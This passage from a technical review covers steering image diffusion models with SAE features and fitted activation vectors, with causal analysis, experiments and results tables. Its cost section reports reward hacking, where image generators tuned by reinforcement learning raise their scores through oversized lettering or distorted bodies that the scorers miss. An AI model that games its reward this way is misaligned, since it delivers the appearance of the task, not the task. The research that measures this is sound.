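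However, smooth averages don't show that each picture changes gradually. If 100 pictures each switched abruptly to the new style, at different strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of pictures in the new style would still rise in a straight line. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* found such jumps by looking at individual sweeps. Styles are also a favourable case for gradual change, because a picture can be partly cyberpunk, whereas an object such as a hat is hard to draw partially.

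*You Can't Have It Both Ways* describes concepts in a way that fits both sets of results. It recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10 concepts, with 50 prompts each, and found that activations for the same concept formed a cluster. A vector from one cluster to another is a useful direction up to the target cluster, but moving further along it is not guaranteed to strengthen the concept. Linear steering is therefore a reasonable approximation over a limited range in image generators, but no one has yet shown that failures of linearity explain why some features do nothing at moderate strengths.

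### Steering can also succeed without a valid feature

The gap between recognition and control runs in both directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the argument using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions:

1. **Association.** Does the activation correlate with the concept? A probe or a feature's top pictures can answer this.
2. **Intervention.** Does changing the activation change the output? A steering experiment answers this for the prompts and strengths that it tested.
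3. **Counterfactual.** For this particular output, would a different activation have produced a different result?

Evidence from one rung does not settle a question on a higher rung. A probe can be accurate when an earlier layer influences both the activation and the output, in which case changing the activation might do nothing. Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to successful steering. If adding a vector makes a language model refuse requests, this shows that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the vector is the model's own mechanism for refusing or that it will work on new kinds of prompt.

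Suppose later layers compute the concept from the two-number activation $(c+n, n)$ as the first number minus the second. Adding $(0, -1)$ then raises the concept by 1, although the second number contains no information about $c$. An experimenter who scored only the concept could not tell this vector from $(1, 0)$, and would prefer $(1, -1)$ to both because it raises the concept by 2. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of indistinguishable explanations an equivalence class. An experimenter who also measured the background could tell all three vectors apart, so side effects, though unwanted, are evidence about what a vector represents.

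Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition under which a part of a model represents a concept if two conditions both hold: it is active on instances of the concept, and manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. A feature that is active on hats but never produces them does not meet this definition, and neither does a fitted vector that produces hats but is inactive when the model draws one.

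### Telling the causes apart

Copying activations between two runs would distinguish between most of the explanations. The experimenter generates two pictures from the same noise, one with the concept and one without, then repeats the second run with activations copied from the first at a chosen layer, step and set of positions. If the concept appears, intervening at that location can produce it, so the problem is the vector or its strength. If the concept does not appear even with the model's own activations, the location or the scene is more likely the problem. Yamamoto and colleagues' component swaps show that this kind of test is practical in a diffusion transformer.

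Further tests change one thing at a time:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A reading direction used for writing | Replace the probe's weights with the decoder direction or mean difference | The concept appears with fewer side effects |
| A misleading label | Inject the feature into many unrelated prompts | The same unexpected property appears each time |
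| Crowding out | Lower the strength | The concept remains and the lost content returns |
| Wrong layer or step | Recompute the vector elsewhere | The new vector works |
| No room in the scene | Keep the vector and change the prompt | It works wherever the concept has a natural place |
| A non-linear effect | Raise the strength in small steps for a single picture | The picture jumps, or turns into something else, while activations are still in their normal range |

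The causes can also compound each other. If a vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the true writing direction, it must be five units long to move the activation one unit along that direction, and it also moves the activation 4.9 units perpendicular to it. The picture then breaks down because the direction is wrong, though the strength appears to be too high. Comparing vectors at equal effect on the concept, as well as at equal length, would reveal this.

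## 2025–2026: choosing vectors by their effect on the image

Researchers usually choose a mean-difference vector or an SAE feature before they know how it will change the image. They can instead search directly for a vector that produces the desired output. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 by fitting a vector to make up for a word missing from the prompt.

Some researchers responded to the failures of SAE steering in other ways. Xu and colleagues improved the search for a feature that responds to the concept, and Cassano and colleagues replaced patches instead of injecting features. Yamamoto and colleagues trained an adapter for its effect on the image. Three works from 2026 instead train additions to the activations.

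### Fitting vectors to a tuned model

Meral and colleagues used constant vectors to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning, which generates pictures, scores them and adjusts the model's weights to raise the score, or reward. One reward program reads the lettering in a picture and compares it with the text in the prompt. GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are networks that predict which pictures people prefer.

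None of these rewards measures a single concept like "hat". The same vectors are used for every prompt, so they can't contain the words "Spin Masters" for one sign and "Tacos Save Lives" for another. A higher score means the generator follows its prompts better or draws more attractive pictures, which is a different task from adding something the prompt doesn't mention.

The vectors are added to the outputs of the blocks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 47 such outputs across its image and text streams. Each output has separate vectors for the prompted and unprompted passes and for the early and late halves of denoising, which makes 47 × 2 × 2 = 188 vectors. With 1,536 numbers each, they total 288,768 numbers, or 1.5% as many as in the adapter that reinforcement learning trained. The fitting works as follows:

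1. Generate pictures with the tuned model.
2. Add noise to them at a randomly chosen level.
3. Run the tuned model and the original on each noisy picture, adding the vectors to the original's activations.
4. Adjust the vectors to bring the two predictions closer together, leaving both models' weights fixed.

Both models predict a velocity, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|V_{s}(x_t, t, y) - V_{\text{tuned}}(x_t, t, y)\big\|^2,$$

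where $s$ is the whole set of vectors, $x_t$ the noisy picture, $y$ the prompt (or an empty one), and $V$ the predicted velocity. The reward does not appear in the loss.

As a baseline, Meral and colleagues added the average difference between the tuned model's activations and the original's. The table gives the share of the tuned model's gain in reward that each set of vectors recovered:

| Model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
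|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, with no penalty for departing from the original model | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| Flux.1 [dev] | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| Flux.1 [dev] | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |

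The share of individual pictures with the requested text exactly right also rose, from 21.4% with the original model to 62.9% with the tuned model and 60.2% with the original model plus fitted vectors. Random vectors of the same lengths lowered the PickScore by 4.7 points, while the fitted ones raised it by 1.4, so the gain depends on the vectors' directions.

Meral and colleagues also trained the vectors from zero without a tuned model, using reinforcement learning and leaving the generator's weights unchanged. These vectors achieved 103.6% of the tuned models' gain on PickScore and 104.6% on legible text.

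### Why averaging missed most of the gain

For PickScore, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Scaling them to the fitted vectors' length raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors.

Legible text was different. Stretching the averaged vectors raised their gain only from 0.07 to 0.20, compared with 0.325 for the fitted ones. Meral and colleagues then split each fitted vector into a part parallel to the average and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part alone gained 0.312, or 96% of the total, and the parallel part 0.078. (The two add up to more than the whole, so the effects are not simply additive.)

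Suppose, for example, that tuning changes a two-number activation by $(4, 0.2)$ on average, and that later layers respond only to the second number. If the best constant shift in the second number is 1, a fit that starts from the average will end at $(4, 1)$. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the fitted one has five times the effect. The average reflects the size of each change in the activations, whether or not that change affects the output.

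The real vectors behave much like this. A shorter fit for legible text, which also started from the average, produced a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to that average. Two vectors can therefore be almost parallel and still differ greatly in how well they steer.

The useful part also lies mostly outside the directions along which the original model's activations vary most. Removing the top eight principal components from the vectors for legible text did not reduce their gain. Keeping only those components preserved just 8% of the gain, although they account for 64% of the squared length of the text-stream vectors. SAEs might miss the useful directions, because training them to reconstruct activations favours whatever varies most, but nobody has tested this.

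The averages in this experiment come from comparing two models on the same noisy pictures. Most steering work compares prompts with and without a concept in one model, so the experiment doesn't show that averages from that comparison miss as much.

### How a constant vector can write different words

The prompt-specific part of the change has to come from the generator's existing weights. Meral and colleagues traced most of it to joint attention, where image tokens receive information from text tokens and from each other.

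Let $m$ be the share of attention that an image token puts on the text. If steering shifts every text key by the same vector $\delta$, the share changes to $m'$, with

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\;e^{\,q^{\top}\delta/\sqrt{d}},$$

where $q$ is the image token's query and $d$ its length in numbers. Take two image tokens that both put 20% of their attention on the text. If the exponent is 1 for the first token, its share rises to 40%. If it is −1 for the second, its share falls to 8%. The shift is the same for both, but their queries differ. What the first token now reads more of is the text of its own prompt, so the same vector can help to write "Spin Masters" on one sign and "Tacos Save Lives" on another. In the real model, normalisation also makes the shift differ between text tokens.

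In a separate cross-attention layer, image tokens attend only to text, so the same shift changes all of an image token's attention scores equally and the softmax cancels it. In a video model with such layers, adding a constant only to the input of the keys recovered none of the gain, while adding one to the whole text input recovered all of it.

To test the explanation, Meral and colleagues had the image tokens of the steered model attend to the text keys and values of the unsteered one. The steered model kept 20.5% of its gain in legible text and 10.5% of its gain in PickScore. The tuned models also lost most of their gains under this swap. When the model tuned for legible text used keys and values from the original model with the fitted vectors added, it kept 95.2% of its gain. With the PickScore vectors, it kept 44.0%. This is good evidence that the fitted vectors change the text stream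 in much the same way as reinforcement learning did.

It also helps to explain why a small part of the vectors produces most of the gain. Vectors fitted only for the text stream, the prompted pass and the early steps contain 35,328 numbers, and they recovered 89.5% of the gain in legible text and 73.7% of the gain in PickScore.

Constant vectors did less well when the original model could not draw the subject at all. Meral and colleagues invented six people and taught each face to Flux.1 [dev] with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one subject. Fitted vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the resulting gain in facial similarity, compared with 81% to 91% for an adapter of the same size. The pictures made with vectors captured the person's general look but often showed someone else. Such an adapter had shown no clear advantage over vectors in the reinforcement-learning experiments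 on images.

### CASL: choosing a feature by what it changes

*CASL* applies the same idea to SAE features. It uses an SAE trained on the innermost activations of a U-Net and finds which of the SAE's 65,536 features are useful for a named edit.

With the SAE fixed, the method trains a linear map from the list of feature values $z$ to a shift in the activation:

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta\,z + b_\Delta.$$

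Training uses a pair of descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face", and 1,000 photographs, with the same CLIP-based objective that Kwon and colleagues used for their smile vectors. The features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ become the features for "smiling".

The steering test then switches off the rest of the map. If only feature $i$ remains, the added vector is

$$\Delta h = \alpha\,z_i\,w_i,$$

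where $w_i$ is that feature's column of $W_\Delta$. The strength depends on $z_i$, so the method adds nothing where the feature is inactive. The direction $w_i$ is also not the feature's decoder direction. Training chose it because it helps to produce a smile. A successful edit therefore shows that the feature's value is a useful signal for where and how strongly to apply a trained direction. It doesn't show that injecting the feature itself would produce a smile.

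To score the edits, *CASL* introduces the Editing Precision Ratio:

$$\mathrm{EPR} = \frac{\text{average absolute change in the target attribute's score}}{\text{average absolute change in the scores of all other attributes}}.$$

The scores come from a classifier trained on the 40 attributes of CelebA. The ratio measures how selective an edit is, not how often it succeeds. If an edit changes the smile score by 4 and the other scores by 1 on average, the ratio is 4. An edit that changes them by 0.4 and 0.1 has the same ratio, even though the change in the smile might be too small to notice. Because the formula uses absolute values, an edit that removes a smile when it should add one can also have a high ratio.

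With ResNet-18 as the classifier, the method had the highest ratio for all five facial attributes tested. For smiling it scored 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the next best method, SwiftEdit. On the other four attributes, each tested on only 32 pictures, its lead was about 0.13 or less. The ranking depends on the classifier. With MobileNetV2, SwiftEdit led on smiling by 4.52 to 3.24, and with a vision transformer *CASL* came first on only one of the five attributes. With VGG16, the "big nose" edit scored 0.90, while passing a photograph through the model without any edit scored 0.91. *CASL* acknowledges that the ratio is sensitive to the classifier and recommends it only for comparisons under a single classifier.

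Another test measured how well the chosen features detect each concept. The top feature for smiling separated smiling from unsmiling faces with 67.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The top 16 features together reached 99.3%. But steering with more features lowered the Editing Precision Ratio. For smiling, the single feature therefore gave a more selective edit than the group of 16, although it detected the concept much less accurately.

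This fits with what *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* notes, that assigning one feature to each concept can be too restrictive when several features share the concept's meaning. Information about smiling may be spread over many features, some of which also carry other attributes and cause side effects when steered. The evidence covers only a few facial attributes and relies on an unstable measure, but few other studies have measured both recognition and control for the same features of an image generator.

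### SteeringDiffusion: a small code for style

*SteeringDiffusion* trains a module that converts the prompt into a short code $r$, typically 16 numbers. This code is the bottleneck, since all the steered blocks receive the same few numbers. Each block converts the code into a scale $\gamma(r)$ and a shift $\beta(r)$, and adds to its activation

$$\Delta = s\,f(t)\,\big(\gamma(r)\odot\tilde h + \beta(r)\big),$$

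where $\tilde h$ is the normalised activation and $s$ the strength that the user sets. The function $f(t)$ is close to 0 at early denoising steps and rises towards the end, so that steering affects texture more than layout. At $s = 0$ the model behaves exactly like the original.

Training updates only the module, using the usual denoising loss on about 250 paintings in the chosen style. The default version has 0.88 million parameters, and training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The term $\beta(r)$ acts like an ordinary steering vector, except that it varies with the prompt, while $\gamma(r)$ also makes the addition depend on the current activation.

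The main comparison is with a LoRA adapter of similar size, trained on the same Art Nouveau pictures. Preservation is the CLIP similarity between steered and unsteered pictures, and style shift is the gain in similarity to real examples of the style:

| Preservation, steering | Preservation, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
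| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

Steering shifted the style 33%, 41% and 80% more than LoRA in these three settings, although in the third it also preserved less of the original. Each increase in $s$ raised the average style shift and lowered preservation for all four styles tested, whereas LoRA's style shift fell again at high strengths. Part of steering's advantage may come from timing, because $f(t)$ restricts it to late steps and the LoRA adapter apparently had no such restriction. Removing $f(t)$ made steering less regular and damaged the content at high strengths.

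A fixed direction extracted from the module's additions achieved about 69% of the module's style shift at the same level of preservation. Much of the effect therefore does not require a vector that changes with the prompt, although the fixed direction disturbed the denoising process more. All these results concern style, and *SteeringDiffusion* does not claim that they extend to objects or fine details. The paper includes no human ratings, so it is unclear how many of the pictures a person would recognise as Art Nouveau.

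### What fitting costs

CASteer's mean-difference vectors take only minutes to compute. Meral and colleagues needed an already tuned model, plus up to 17 hours on an H100 graphics card for each image model. Without a tuned model, reinforcement learning took 123 to 183 hours on a newer type of card. The vectors needed few prompts, however, and for legible text 64 were enough to recover nearly all the gain. *CASL* needs about six hours to train its SAE and then a separate map for each concept.

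Optimisation can also raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined versions of Flux.1 [dev] tuned with reinforcement learning to produce legible text. One scored 0.95 on the text reader, but it had learned to draw oversized lettering in unnatural scenes. People compared its pictures with those from the original model, a less heavily tuned version that scored 0.87, and Wang and colleagues' own method. They chose the heavily tuned model's picture as the best in quality 8.1% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the less heavily tuned version and 33.1% for the original. They saw no difference in text accuracy between the tuned models in 82.6% of cases.

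The problem also occurs in image generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of the image generator Janus-Pro, each with a different reward: a preference score, an object detector, a model that checks the picture against the prompt, and a combination of the first two. All four versions drew distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies. The scorers mostly did not penalise these defects. On 202 pairs of pictures, one with artefacts and one without, the preference score was higher for the clean picture 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

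Vectors fitted to match a tuned model's predictions reproduce its faults as well as its gains, so they don't protect against a bad reward. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for PickScore reduced the variation in colour to 55.0% of the original model's and the variety among pictures from the same prompt to 51.7%. The fitted vectors reduced them to 54.2% and 52.2%.

Human ratings show that the damage was not severe in this case. People preferred the steered pictures to the original model's in 64% of comparisons for PickScore and 60% for legible text, counting ties as half. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports a worse trade-off with Stable Diffusion 3. People found that tuning for PickScore lowered image quality and that tuning for text made the pictures less attractive. The base models and training differ, so each tuned model needs to be checked separately.

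*SteeringDiffusion* is less exposed to this problem because it is trained on real paintings with the usual denoising loss, not on the CLIP scores used to evaluate it. *CASL* is trained on CLIP, so its separate attribute classifiers are important despite their disagreements.

### Does a fitted vector show that the model has a direction for the concept?

When a fitted vector works, a constant shift is enough to produce the effect. Joshi and colleagues' argument implies that the generator may still not represent the concept along that direction.

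Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small shifts, the change in a model's output is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to the activation. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same output, and so do infinitely many others. In the earlier example, $(4, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the same effect because later layers don't use the first number.

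Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. In two language models, they compared mean-difference vectors with the direction of greatest variation for traits such as politeness and sentiment. The two kinds of vector had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their outputs received similar scores. The scores could also be similar because the vectors hardly changed the output, which is a real possibility when two vectors point partly in opposite directions.

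Meral and colleagues found a clearer case in an image generator when they fitted vectors for legible text twice, starting once from the average and once from zero. The two sets achieved almost the same gain, 0.324 and 0.317, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33. This is evidence against treating either set as the model's only direction for legible text.

However, the change that training made to the average had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the vectors fitted from zero, so the two fits agree closely on the part that affects the lettering. Most of the disagreement comes from the average itself, which has little effect on the lettering. Optimisation can find strange directions, as Hewitt's vectors showed, but two fits would be unlikely to agree this closely if each had found an arbitrary quirk. The vectors also work on prompts and random seeds that were not used in the fitting.

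Fitting therefore supports the claim that the generator has a reproducible direction for control, but gives much less support to the claim that the generator uses this direction to represent a concept. Testing the second claim would require checking whether the unsteered model's activations lie further along the vector when it writes the text correctly. For rewards that combine many abilities, there may be no single concept to find.

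Fitting could also complement the activation-copying test for features that recognise a concept but fail to produce it. If copying activations at some location produces the concept but careful fitting there does not, perhaps no constant shift is enough.
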